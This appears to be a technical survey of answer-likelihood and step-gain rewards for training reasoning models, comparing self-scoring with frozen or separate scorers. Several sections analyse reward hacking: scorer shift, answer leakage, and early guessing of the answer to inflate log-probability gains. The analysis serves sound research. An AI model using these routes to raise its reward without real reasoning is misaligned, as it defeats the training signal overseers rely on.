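# Policy-as-scorer bias and the gaming of answer-likelihood step rewards

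## How a model comes to score its own reasoning steps

Answer-likelihood rewards train language models that reason in writing before they answer. Each training example pairs a question with a known answer, which is hidden from the model while it reasons. A scorer then measures how probable the known answer has become, and training makes reasoning that raised this probability more likely in future. Some methods give one reward for the whole piece of reasoning, and others give one for each step. The scorer is often the model being trained. This saves memory and has given good results on question-answering benchmarks, but it also means the reward can rise without any change in the reasoning.

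The *policy* is the language model being trained, which writes both the reasoning and the answer. The *trace* consists of the reasoning text and any tool calls and results that come before the final answer. The *reference answer* is the known answer in the training data. The *scorer* is the model that computes the probability of the reference answer. It can be the policy itself, an older copy of the policy or an unrelated model. *Self-scoring* means that the current policy is the scorer.

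### Why use a probability at all

Reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward for every attempt. In mathematics and programming, a short program can supply it by comparing the final result with the right one or by running tests, and the attempt earns 1 or 0. This can work well, but even a simple numerical answer can be hard to check. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, point out that if the reference answer is 8/5, then "1.6" is also correct, and so is the same fraction in typesetting code. In law, medicine or chemistry, the right answer may be a sentence that could be worded in many other ways. Fiction is even harder to score. Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, trained a model to plan the next chapter of a novel. This task has no correct output, so the only reference is the chapter that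 the author wrote.

One way around this is to have a second language model judge whether the answer matches. Zhou and colleagues object that the judge has to be good, that it takes up memory throughout training, and that the policy may learn to produce answers the judge accepts instead of correct ones. That last problem is *reward hacking*, earning more reward without doing better at the task the reward is meant to measure.

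An answer-likelihood reward is based on the probability the scorer assigns to the known reference answer after the trace, so it needs no separate judging step. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) states the underlying assumption that the probability a model gives to the correct answer reflects how well its reasoning leads there. How far this holds depends partly on *calibration*, the match between a model's probabilities and how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right on about 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.8. If training makes a model more confident in general, its probabilities can change even if it gets the same number of questions right.

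### Reading off the score

At every position in a text, a language model outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To score a trace, the training software replaces whatever answer the policy gave with the reference answer and runs the scorer once over the combined text. The software then looks up the probability the scorer gave to each token of the reference answer. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) note in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* that this method doesn't require sampling an answer.

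A punctuation mark at the join between the trace and the answer can belong to different tokens depending on what follows it. Zhou and colleagues therefore end the trace one character early, inside the tag that opens the answer, where the token boundary is stable.

There are three common ways to turn the token probabilities into a reward:

- The *probability* of the whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities.
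- The *mean token probability*, which is their plain average.
- The *log-probability*, which is the sum of their logarithms, often divided by the number of tokens. Some papers report perplexity, the exponential of minus that per-token average, where lower is better.

An example from Yu and colleagues shows how much the score depends on the way token probabilities are combined. A three-token answer has probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. If the first rises to 0.05, the product increases fivefold, from 0.0063 to 0.0315, and the log-probability goes from −5.07 to −3.46, but the mean only rises from 0.537 to 0.550. Yu and colleagues prefer the mean because one unexpected synonym can make the product very small. They also subtract the score the answer gets with no reasoning before it, so that an easy question does not earn a high reward by default. With a 7-billion-parameter model, their method averaged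 53.6 over seven benchmarks, against 52.6 for rule-checked rewards.

Unlike the others, the plain probability of the reference answer equals the policy's chance of answering correctly from that trace, provided that only one exact string counts as correct and the policy is its own scorer. If that chance is 0.3, sampling answers and checking them gives a reward of 1 about three times in ten and 0 otherwise, while using the probability as the reward gives 0.3 every time. Zhou and colleagues prove that the two rewards are equal on average and that the second gives a less noisy training signal.

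Using an answer's probability as the reward breaks down when answers are long. If each token in a hundred-token answer has probability 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 1 in 38,000, which leaves almost nothing to learn from, while its log-probability is a moderate −10.5. The results of Kwiatkowski and colleagues fit this arithmetic. On mathematics problems with short answers, the forms of the reward gave similar success rates. On long proofs and open-ended instructions, training with the probability reward made no progress, and log-probability was the only form that did well in every setting they tried.

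All three forms are limited because they reward closeness to one particular string. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DARL*, criticize such rewards for fitting the policy too tightly to the reference wording, which hurts most in tasks like writing, where many answers are acceptable.

### From rewards to updates

Most of these methods train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares the rewards of several traces the policy writes for the same question. The algorithm calculates each trace's *advantage* by subtracting the group's average reward from the trace's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 become advantages of about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The update makes the tokens of the first trace more likely and those of the last less likely, and the middle two contribute nothing. If every trace earns the same reward, the group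 provides no training signal. This often happens when questions are hard and the only reward is for a correct final answer.

### A reward for each step

Giving one reward to a whole trace has another drawback. An agent might run three good searches and then misread the last result, and all its tokens share the blame. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, a method known as IGPO, deal with this by scoring the reference answer after every turn. In their setting a turn consists of some reasoning, a web search and the text that comes back. Write a₁ … aₙ for the tokens of the reference answer. The score after turn t is the average log-probability per token:

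sₜ = (1/n) Σⱼ log p(aⱼ | question, trace up to turn t, a₁ … aⱼ₋₁)

and the reward for turn t is the *step gain*:

gₜ = sₜ − sₜ₋₁

Here s₀ is the score given the question alone. The reward for the final turn, in which the agent answers, is instead the word overlap between its answer and the reference (the F1 score, from 0 to 1), or a penalty if the output is malformed. The scorer is the current policy. Wang and colleagues apply a *stop-gradient* to the gain, so training treats it as a fixed number and does not differentiate through the scorer.

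The following example uses invented numbers. The question is which river runs through the capital of Austria, and the reference answer is "Danube", which counts as one token. Step 1 of the trace is a plan to identify the capital first. Step 2 states that the capital is Vienna and that Vienna lies on the Danube. Step 3 is a double-check.

| Point in the trace | Log-probability of the answer | Probability | Step gain |
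|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | −3.0 | 0.05 | |
| After step 1 | −2.6 | 0.07 | 0.4 |
| After step 2 | −0.2 | 0.82 | 2.4 |
| After step 3 | −0.1 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

The gains add up to 2.9, the total change from −3.0 to −0.1, because the sum (s₁ − s₀) + (s₂ − s₁) + (s₃ − s₂) adds and subtracts each intermediate score once, leaving s₃ − s₀. A trace therefore can't increase its total gain by lowering the answer's probability and then raising it again. The total depends only on where the trace starts and ends, and the split between steps depends only on *when* the probability moved. If step 2 had just guessed "probably the Danube", it might have received about the same gain of 2.4. This is an example of *answer leakage*, in which the answer appears in the scored text without reasoning that supports it.

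IGPO credits each turn with its own reward plus all the later ones, undiscounted in the reported runs. Before any rescaling, and leaving out the reward for the final answer, step 1 would receive 2.9, step 2 would receive 2.5 and step 3 would receive 0.1. An early step with a small gain therefore gets credit for the later gains it made possible. IGPO also standardises the gains within each group, separately from the final-answer rewards. This changes the totals slightly because it subtracts the group's average gain from every turn, so a trace with more turns has more subtracted in total.

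*A²TGPO* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) compares each turn only with turns at the same depth instead of pooling early and late turns, because an agent that has read nothing is in a different position from one that has read four documents. It also measures the difference in probability instead of log-probability. In the Danube example, the gains become roughly 0.02, 0.74 and 0.09, so step 3 now scores higher than step 1, the reverse of their order with logarithms. The choice of measure can therefore change which step gets more credit, though it had little effect on final performance when Wang and colleagues tried both (an average F1 of 60.2 with logarithms and 59.4 without).

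Two of the cases that Wang and colleagues print show what gains look like in practice. One question asks for the birthday of the mother of Augusta Marie of Holstein-Gottorp, a seventeenth-century noblewoman. The agent's first search, for Augusta Marie herself, had a gain of −0.39. The second identified her mother (+0.45), and the third found the mother's date of birth (+0.78). Wang and colleagues count the first search as a failure, though many people would start there. The other question is "Who is the author of Childhood?", and the reference answer is Leo Tolstoy. The agent found Nathalie Sarraute, who did write a book called *Childhood*, but the gain was −0.81 because it measures movement towards the reference answer, which is usually but not always movement towards the truth.

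A 7-billion-parameter model trained with IGPO reached an average F1 of 60.2 on seven question-answering datasets, against 51.9 for GRPO with the same settings and only the final-answer reward. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the scores were 48.9 and 32.3. Scoring the turns adds almost no computation, because the software appends one copy of the reference answer per turn and restricts which text each copy can attend to, so a single pass scores all the copies.

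One run removed the final-answer reward and trained on step gains only. The larger model reached 53.5 and the smaller one 34.6, slightly better than with the final-answer reward alone. Accuracy held up even though the policy's own probabilities were the main training signal, which is real evidence against a quick collapse. But Wang and colleagues go too far in concluding that the gain reward is not subject to reward hacking. The policy supplied the gains in every run that used them, so the comparison doesn't show how a different scorer would have performed. Search is also a favourable setting, because much of the text that moves the probability comes from a search engine, not the policy. *IG-Search* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) makes a related criticism, that IGPO's gain doesn't separate the reasoning, the query and the retrieved documents. A trace of pure reasoning contains no outside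 text, so the policy writes everything it scores.

### Who does the scoring

Self-scoring is convenient because the policy is already in memory. A more principled reason for it is that the score can be read as the policy's own chance of success only if the policy computes it. With any other scorer, the score is that model's chance of answering correctly after reading the policy's trace. The drawback is that the scorer's weights change during training, so the same trace can earn a different score a thousand updates later. Dou (2026), in *CIGPO*, gives this *scorer shift* as one of the reasons for using a frozen model to compute step gains for an agent that reads documents.

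Several compromises lie between those positions. A *rollout snapshot* is the policy as it stood when it wrote the current batch of traces, so it trails the policy by a few updates at most. IG-Search uses one, as does *TREEHCA* (Mukherjee, Carleton and colleagues, 2026), which finds turns where the answer's log-probability fell and has the agent try again from just before them. A *lagged scorer* trails further behind and is updated by periodically copying or averaging weights, as in *NOVER* (2025). A *frozen scorer* is an unchanging copy from the start of training. Gurung and Lapata use one for their novels, and *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) uses one to score an agent's clarifying questions. A *separate scorer* is a different model. *Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text* (Ranard, 2026) uses two of these. It has models forecast the hidden ends of equations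 in recent papers, then measures how much each forecast helps two unrelated models predict the real text. It is a benchmark and involves no reinforcement learning.

Self-scoring is common among the reinforcement learning methods. Zhou and colleagues and Yu and colleagues use it to compute whole-trace rewards, while IGPO and A²TGPO use it to compute step gains. *GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026) also uses it, rewarding a whole response with the summed log-probability of the answer.

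| Scorer | Method | Source | What it computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | VeriFree | Zhou and colleagues | Probability of the whole answer |
| Current policy | RLPR | Yu and colleagues | Mean token probability, minus the same without reasoning |
| Current policy | IGPO | Wang and colleagues | Change in mean log-probability per turn |
| Current policy | A²TGPO | Chen and colleagues | Change in length-normalised probability per turn |
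| Current policy | GeneralThinker | Piao and Park | Summed log-probability |
| Rollout snapshot | IG-Search | Liang and colleagues | Log-probability with the retrieved documents, minus the average with random ones |
| Rollout snapshot | TREEHCA | Mukherjee and colleagues | Change in mean log-probability per turn, to guide resampling and weight credit |
| Lagged copy | NOVER | *NOVER* | Length-adjusted perplexity, ranked within the group |
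| Frozen copy | VR-CLI | Gurung and Lapata | Percentage improvement in perplexity |
| Frozen copy | CIGPO | Dou | Change in log-probability per turn |
| Frozen reference | CIGAsk | *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* | Counterfactual gain from a clarifying question |
| Separate model | Equation benchmark | Ranard | Gain in clipped log-probability per token; no training |

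## What changes when the policy is also the scorer

If the scorer is a frozen or separate model, training can raise an answer-likelihood reward only by changing what the policy writes. When the policy scores itself, the reward can also rise because the policy has become more likely to give the reference answer after the same text. This is often a real improvement, since a policy that gives the right answer more often is more useful.

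### Two terms in the gradient

Write q for the question, z for a trace, a for the reference answer and θ for the policy's weights. The policy writes trace z with probability π(z | q), and the trace earns a reward R(z). The expected reward is the sum over all possible traces:

J(θ) = Σ π(z | q) · R(z)

Under self-scoring, both factors depend on θ. Training moves the weights along the gradient ∇J, the direction in which J rises fastest, and the product rule splits that gradient in two:

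∇J = Σ R(z) · ∇π(z | q) + Σ π(z | q) · ∇R(z)

No one can sum over every possible trace. But ∇π equals π times ∇log π, so both sums turn into averages (E) over traces that the policy actually writes:

∇J = E[ R(z) · ∇log π(z | q) + ∇R(z) ]

Kwiatkowski and colleagues prove that, for any reward R that depends on the policy's weights θ, the gradient of the expected reward has two parts. The *trace term* makes high-scoring traces more likely. The *answer term* changes the weights so that the same trace earns a higher score. If another model does the scoring, R does not depend on θ and the answer term is zero.

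With a log-probability reward, the answer term is ∇log π(a | q, z). This is the same as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to reproduce a given answer, except that the prompt includes the trace. If the reward is the plain probability, this term is multiplied by π(a | q, z), so a trace that makes the answer unlikely contributes little.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the difference with a trace that ends in "a total of 7 apples" when the right answer is 6. A log-probability reward still trains the policy to answer 6 after that trace, which teaches it to ignore its own reasoning. For a one-token answer with probability p, the gradient with respect to the answer's logit (the raw number that the network converts into a probability) is 1 − p for the log-probability reward and p(1 − p) for the probability reward.

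| Probability of the answer after the trace | Push, log-probability reward | Push, probability reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

With log probabilities, a trace that points to the wrong number gets almost ten times the push of one that makes the right number nearly certain, but with plain probabilities it gets less than a quarter of the other trace's push.

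### Methods that keep the answer term

Zhou and colleagues' VeriFree keeps the answer term and weights it by the probability. The log-probability rewards that Kwiatkowski and colleagues test keep it at full weight. JEPO (Jensen's evidence lower bound policy optimisation) also keeps the answer term. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed JEPO, in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, for answers that no program can check.

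JEPO starts from the policy's chance of giving the reference answer, averaged over all the traces it might write. Suppose half of its traces give the answer a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1. The average is 0.5, and its logarithm is −0.69. A log-probability reward averages the logarithms instead, which gives −1.20. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average, so the log-probability reward is a lower bound on the logarithm of the policy's average chance. JEPO tightens the bound by sampling several traces and taking the logarithm of the average probability they give the answer.

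Each trace then gets credit for what it adds to its group. If four traces give the answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the logarithm of the average is −1.20. Without the first trace it would be −2.30, so that trace's raw advantage is +1.10. Each of the others has a raw advantage of −0.20.

Zhou and colleagues object that JEPO gives the answer term a fixed weight of 1, however poor the trace. This is true of the single-trace version. The multi-trace version uses the logarithm of a group average, whose gradient weights each trace by its share of the group's total probability, here 0.75 for the strong trace and 0.08 for each weak one. The objection still applies to hard questions on which every trace is poor, because the weights always add up to 1.

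How much the answer term helps seems to depend on the task. On MATH, a set of competition problems with short answers, Tang and colleagues got the best results by giving the term a weight of 0.01 or less. They suspect that a larger weight makes the policy memorise answers regardless of the trace. But on long proofs, the policy ended up worse without the term. Their explanation is that a trace for a short problem already contains the solution, while a trace for a proof is an outline that the policy must still learn to turn into a proof. The evidence for proofs is weak because Tang and colleagues measured the log-probability of held-out reference proofs, which is what the answer term directly trains, and did not grade any proofs that the policy wrote.

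Zhou and colleagues also describe JEPO as consistently worse than training with checked answers, but Tang and colleagues found it modestly better than that method in a run with a 70-billion-parameter model, where it reached about 70% on MATH. Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared JEPO with the plain log-probability reward on two 3-billion-parameter models, using four traces per question. JEPO solved 43.2% of MATH problems with one model and 54.0% with the other, while the log-probability reward solved 40.6% and 51.7%. They ran each setting only twice, and for some settings the two runs differed by about as much as the methods did. They conclude that JEPO's extra complexity was not worth it.

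### Why a stop-gradient does not hold the scorer still

IGPO removes the answer term with a stop-gradient. RLPR has no answer term either. Yu and colleagues write RLPR's gradient as the reward times the gradient of the response's log-probability, which is correct only if the reward is treated as a constant.

Under self-scoring, a stop-gradient changes how training computes the update but leaves the scorer's weights free to move. Suppose an update makes trace z more likely, with learning rate η and advantage A. The weights move by ηA∇log π(z | q), and the score s of a different, unchanged trace z′ moves by approximately

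Δs(z′) ≈ ηA · ∇s(z′) · ∇log π(z | q)

where the last product is a dot product of two gradients. The change is zero only if the gradients are perpendicular. That is unlikely when the same layers produce every token. A trace that works its way from Vienna to the Danube trains the policy to write "Danube" after text about Vienna, and the scorer's job is to predict "Danube" after text about Vienna.

Training can also raise the answer's probability more directly. RLPR applies its reward to the whole response, including the answer that the policy wrote, and IGPO rewards the final answer for its overlap with the reference. Whenever the policy's answer matches the reference, the update includes the answer term, ∇log π(a | q, z). This also happens in ordinary reinforcement learning with checked answers. Zhou and colleagues prove that, if only one string is correct, the gradient of that ordinary method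 equals VeriFree's on average and contains both terms. Both kinds of training can therefore raise the answer's probability, but under self-scoring the updated weights also compute the next rewards.

*P2S* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes this loop further than most methods. At each update, the current policy sees the question and the reference answer and writes several candidate solutions. P2S keeps the one that leads the policy to give the answer the highest log-probability. It then scores each step of an ordinary trace by how much the trace so far raises the probability of some later part of that solution. The policy therefore writes the solution, selects it and scores traces against it. Zhong and colleagues call this a virtuous cycle because a better policy supplies better supervision. If the policy drifted, its supervision would drift too, but their combined reward limits this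 risk by using these scores only for questions on which every trace failed.

### Splitting a rise in reward

A rising reward curve mixes the effect of new traces with the effect of a new scorer. Saving an earlier checkpoint makes it possible to separate them. Take a fixed set of questions, have the old and new policies write traces for them, and let the old scorer rate both sets. With invented numbers, the average log-probability of the reference answer might be:

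| | Old scorer | New scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Old traces | −2.0 | −1.3 |
| New traces | −1.7 | −0.8 |

The training curve shows only the total rise of 1.2, from −2.0 to −0.8. The old scorer gives the new traces −1.7, so the change in what the policy writes accounts for 0.3, or a quarter of the rise (the *trace part*). Replacing the old scorer with the new one adds the remaining 0.9 (the *scorer part*).

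The split depends on the order of the two changes. Changing the scorer first, while keeping the old traces, attributes 0.7 to the scorer and leaves 0.5 for the traces. The two orders differ by 0.2 because the new scorer gains more on the new traces than on the old ones. Neither order is more correct and the calculation takes little compute, so it is best to report both results, or their average (0.4 for the traces and 0.8 for the scorer).

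A large scorer part can reflect useful learning. The policy may have learned to draw the right conclusion from a sound argument it used to misread, or picked up a fact it needs for the last step. But it may also have learned something trivial. At the start of their proof experiments, Tang and colleagues saw a large improvement in the likelihood of the reference proofs in every run, including supervised runs with no trace, and they attributed it to the models learning the answer format. Under a self-scored reward, that improvement would have counted as progress.

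A large trace part doesn't prove that the reasoning improved either, because traces that leak the answer also raise the old scorer's ratings. Having the old policy write answers after the new traces would show whether the traces help it answer correctly, but not whether they contain an argument or only a good guess.

### Which shifts cancel

Scorer shift often does less harm than its size suggests, because most updates use differences between scores. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so if the score of every trace for a question rises by 0.9, the advantages stay the same. More generally, Kwiatkowski and colleagues prove that subtracting any quantity that doesn't depend on the trace leaves the expected trace term unchanged, because the probabilities of all traces sum to 1 and so their gradients sum to zero.

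Step gains have a similar protection. The same scorer produces the scores before and after a step, so a shift that affects both equally cancels out in the difference, even if the shift is larger for one trace than for another.

A score shift that favours some kinds of trace does not cancel. Suppose four traces answer the same question, and the last two end with a confident summary. In the table, the equal shift adds 0.9 to every score, while the uneven shift adds 0.6 to the plain traces and 1.2 to the confident ones.

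| Trace | Original score | Advantage | After equal shift | Advantage | After uneven shift | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, plain | −1.0 | +1.34 | −0.1 | +1.34 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 2, plain | −1.2 | +0.45 | −0.3 | +0.45 | −0.6 | −1.41 |
| 3, confident | −1.4 | −0.45 | −0.5 | −0.45 | −0.2 | +1.41 |
| 4, confident | −1.6 | −1.34 | −0.7 | −1.34 | −0.4 | 0 |

The average score rises by 0.9 in both cases, so a plot of the mean reward would look the same. But the uneven shift moves trace 3 from below average to the best in the group, and the next update will make confident summaries like it more common.

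A shift in the scorer's confidence distorts step gains only if it begins partway through a trace. If seeing any search result made the scorer more confident, the first search would earn a larger gain, because the score for the question alone would be unchanged. IGPO standardises early and late turns together, so first searches would look better than later ones. A²TGPO compares turns at the same depth, which would remove the effect as long as every trace began with a search.

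Whether a shift is equal across traces also depends on the form of the reward. Suppose the answer's probability doubles after each of two traces, from 0.1 to 0.2 after one and from 0.4 to 0.8 after the other. Both log-probabilities rise by 0.69, but the gap between the probabilities grows from 0.3 to 0.6. VeriFree subtracts the average reward of the other traces but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its trace term would double.

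VeriFree's answer term lacks even this partial protection, because Zhou and colleagues subtract the average only in the trace term. If the answer's probability rose from 0.2 to 0.6 for every trace, the trace term would stay at zero, but the weight on the answer term would triple.

The cancellation also applies to RLPR, which subtracts the score the answer gets without any reasoning. That score is the same for every trace of a question, so GRPO would have removed it anyway. Yet when Yu and colleagues left the subtraction out, performance fell by 2.7 points on TheoremQA, a test of applying theorems to science problems, and by 2.4 on the mathematics benchmark Minerva. The most likely reason is that RLPR also raises negative results of the subtraction to zero, so traces that did worse than no reasoning tie with one another. Chance variation between runs could also explain some of the difference.

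### What a self-scored reward guarantees

The best argument for self-scoring is that, with VeriFree's reward, gains from the scorer part are real gains in accuracy. The reward is the policy's own probability of giving the reference answer, so an increase from either part of the split means the policy will give that answer more often.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues ran a fairly clean test because they used exact matching for both training and evaluation. They compared the probability reward with a reward for sampling a matching answer, using two models and two mathematics datasets. When the trained policies sampled their answers, the success rates for the two rewards were within about two points of each other in all four comparisons. When the policies always chose the most likely token, those trained with the probability reward scored 0.4 to 3.2 points higher. These results are roughly what theory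 predicts for two rewards with the same average.

The guarantee applies only to the questions in the training set, so a policy can satisfy it by memorising answers. It also assumes that each correct answer has a single form. Zhou and colleagues tested how much this matters by collecting several equivalent correct answers for each of a set of mathematics problems, and training with all of them helped slightly. Finally, the guarantee holds only if the reward is the plain probability of the answer. RLPR instead uses the mean token probability, which can exceed 0.5 for an answer that the policy would produce less than 1% of the time.

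Even when all the conditions hold, the guarantee covers only answers, not reasoning. A policy that had memorised every answer could write nonsense before giving the answer and still earn the full reward. Zhong and colleagues similarly criticise rewards based only on the final answer, which they say a model can reach through flawed logic.

Log-probability rewards can favour traces that make no difference. For example, one policy's traces might give the correct answer a probability of 0.9 half the time and 0.1 the other half, while another policy gives it 0.5 whatever the trace contains. Both are right half the time, and both get the same average reward if the reward is the probability itself. With a log-probability reward, the first averages −1.20 and the second −0.69. *RLP* (2025), which trains a model to write a thought before predicting the next token of ordinary text, proves that the average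 log-probability reaches its upper bound exactly when the prediction is the same after every thought, for example "when the predictor ignores the thought". This pushes training towards traces that don't affect the answer, though the gain from better traces can outweigh it.

### VeriFree and RLPR in practice

Both methods improved accuracy on tests that don't use the policy's own probabilities. Zhou and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects, all with reference answers shorter than seven tokens. Their comparison runs used a separate 1.5-billion-parameter model to judge whether each answer matched the reference. The two tests, MMLU-Pro and the graduate-level SuperGPQA, are multiple-choice.

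| Model size | MMLU-Pro: untrained | Judge model | VeriFree | SuperGPQA: untrained | Judge model | VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 33.3 | 47.0 | 46.9 | 17.4 | 24.5 | 24.8 |
| 4 billion | 47.2 | 63.0 | 63.5 | 24.7 | 34.3 | 35.1 |
| 8 billion | 59.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 | 31.0 | 37.1 | 38.0 |

VeriFree matched or slightly beat the judge at every size without having to run one. In another run, training without any mathematics questions still improved mathematics scores, which is hard to explain by memorised answers.

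Zhou and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.82 between MMLU-Pro accuracy and the average probability of the reference answer while training their largest model. They conclude that this probability is a good proxy for reasoning ability. But the correlation is across checkpoints of a single run, and any two quantities that rise during training will correlate. The correlation doesn't show how much of the rise in probability came from better traces. Their ablations vary the token boundary, the subtraction of the group average and the set of accepted answers, but the policy is the scorer in all of them.

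RLPR's results cover more model families. RLPR raised a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model's average over seven benchmarks from 19.9 to 26.0, compared with 25.3 for rule-checked rewards. It raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average from 35.6 to 42.3, compared with 38.5 for rule-checked rewards. Yu and colleagues also compared RLPR with VeriFree on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, where RLPR averaged 53.6 and VeriFree averaged 49.4.

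The two methods also differ in their training questions and in how they combine token probabilities, so that last gap doesn't isolate the effect of the answer term. The second difference can have a large effect. When Yu and colleagues replaced the mean token probability in RLPR with the likelihood of the whole answer, the TheoremQA score fell from 55.4 to 33.5, below the untrained model's 41.4. VeriFree also uses whole-answer likelihood but scored 47.6 on the same test, perhaps because it trains only on short answers.

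Yu and colleagues tried other scorers, but only outside training. They had human annotators mark a publicly released model's responses to 50 mathematics questions and 50 general ones as right or wrong, then measured how often a score ranked a right response above a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A rule-based checker reached 0.95 on mathematics but only 0.61 on general questions, and a trained judge model reached 0.92 and 0.69. Answer probabilities from a Qwen model with just half a billion parameters beat the judge on both. Larger scorers did better still on general questions, and the scores had almost no correlation with response length.

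None of these scorers had written the responses, so the test supports answer-likelihood scoring in general but gives no reason to prefer self-scoring. It suggests a small separate scorer might be good enough. It can't show whether the ranking would hold during training, when thousands of updates can shift the policy toward whatever raises the score.

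## Guessing or restating the answer early in the reasoning

One of the easiest ways to raise the score is to write the answer in the trace before working it out. The policy might guess the answer or repeat one from a search result. If the words match the reference answer, the scorer will usually give that answer a high probability from then on, even if nothing in the trace supports it.

### Why a stated answer becomes more likely

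Language models learn to copy because ordinary text repeats itself. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) counted repeated words in English Wikipedia and found that the more often a word had already appeared in a passage, the more likely it was to appear again. A model trained to predict such text makes smaller errors if it assigns higher probability to words that have already appeared.

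Mentioning a word can make a model more likely to repeat it, even when the word is irrelevant. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan et al., 2025) tested five models on unfinished sentences such as "Greece is located on the continent of", with or without other text in front. Adding "Japan is in Asia" made "Asia" more likely as the next word, and so did adding just "Asia". Even a random word such as "Promotion" became more likely after appearing once. These words usually started with probabilities between 0.00001 and 0.001, and the added text could multiply those probabilities by 10 to 100.

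Niu and colleagues call this *contextual entrainment*. They traced it to between 3% and 10% of the models' attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another. Switching those heads off greatly weakened the effect. *Induction heads* do another kind of copying, which needs a cue. When the start of an earlier sequence appears again, the model continues it the same way. A trace containing "the answer is Danube" could trigger both kinds of copying if the final answer begins with "the answer is".

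Raising the answer's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 hardly changes a probability reward, but it adds 4.6 to the log-probability. A tenfold increase adds 2.3. In the Danube example from the first section, the step that found the answer gained 2.4, so a log-probability reward could give about as much credit for merely mentioning an unlikely answer.

The effect also holds for whole sentences. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) measured it the same way a step gain is calculated, by taking a sentence's average log-probability per token with some added text and subtracting the average without it. They scored sentences like "Paris is part of France" as replies to questions like "Which country is Tokyo in?". Including the sentence in the prompt raised its score by an average of 2.02 across six models, although it didn't answer the question.

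Larger models are also affected. In one model family, the effect on survey opinions fell only from 3.91 to 3.35 between the 0.6-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions. False statements can also lead models to give wrong answers where they would otherwise be correct. When the prompt included a sentence like "Tokyo is part of France", an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy fell from 79.4% to 22.4%, and the instruction-tuned version's fell from 79.2% to 55.3%.

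### A derivation and a guess with the same gain

Step 2 of the Danube trace derived the answer soundly and received a reward of 2.4, but a bare "Probably the Danube" could have received about the same reward, as could "The capital is Budapest, which lies on the Danube", which names the wrong capital but the right river.

A correct guess can also reduce the credit given to a later derivation. Suppose step 1 had guessed the Danube and raised the score from −3.0 to −0.2, a gain of 2.8. A sound derivation in step 2 might then raise the score only to −0.1, a gain of 0.1. Under IGPO, which adds later gains to each step's credit, the derivation's credit would fall from 2.5 to 0.1, although the trace's total gain would still be 2.9.

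### When guessing pays

The policy can't see the reference answer, so its guesses are often wrong. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.30 if the trace contains no guess, 0.95 after a correct guess and 0.02 after a wrong one. If 30% of guesses are right, the average probability after guessing is

0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.02 ≈ 0.30

which is the same as without a guess. The average log-probability, however, falls from −1.20 to

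0.30 × log 0.95 + 0.70 × log 0.02 ≈ −2.75

The first calculation ends in a tie because a policy that guesses as it would have answered, and then mostly sticks to its guess, is making the same choice earlier. Taking the logarithm breaks the tie against guessing, because a fall to 0.02 lowers a log-probability reward far more than a rise to 0.95 raises it. With these numbers, about 70% of guesses would have to be right before guessing raised the average reward.

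The table compares this firm guess with some alternatives, again using invented numbers.

| What the trace does | How often it names the right answer | Probability if it does | Probability if it doesn't | Average probability | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no guess | – | – | – | 0.30 | −1.20 |
| Makes a firm guess | 30% | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.30 | −2.75 |
| Makes a tentative guess | 30% | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.30 | −1.39 |
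| Lists three candidates | 75% | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.30 | −1.43 |
| Makes a better-informed firm guess | 80% | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.76 | −0.82 |

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that rewarding correct final answers teaches models to guess and then check, because this always beats giving up. A policy that gives no answer gets no reward, so a wrong guess can't lower its reward. The incentive is different with an answer-likelihood reward, because the software inserts the reference answer whatever the policy wrote, and a trace without a guess still receives its reward of 0.30 or −1.20.

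Training can reinforce an individual correct guess even when guessing earns a lower reward on average than not guessing. Suppose a group of four traces contains one correct guess, one wrong guess and two traces with no guess. With log-probability rewards, their GRPO advantages are about +1.09, −1.63, +0.27 and +0.27. The correct guess has the largest advantage, so the policy becomes more likely to repeat that guess if the same question comes up again.

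### What changes the calculation

Repeated training on a question can turn a guess into a memorised answer. A policy may also remember answers from its original training. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that 3,321 of its 9,000 training questions lacked supporting documents in the collection the agent searched. An agent rewarded only for its final answers still got 1,697 of those questions right at least once. Zhao and colleagues attribute this mainly to memory, though other documents may sometimes have helped. With IGPO, 698 of the unsupported questions had both right and wrong answers in the same group, so the policy was learning from guesses on those questions too.

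Memory of the answer raises the reward less if it already raises the score for the question alone. An answer that starts at a probability of 0.9 can gain at most 0.11 in log-probability. *Dr. Free* (2026) uses this effect to train a model that writes questions for search agents, giving it a small reward when a scorer already assigns the answer a high probability without the retrieved passage.

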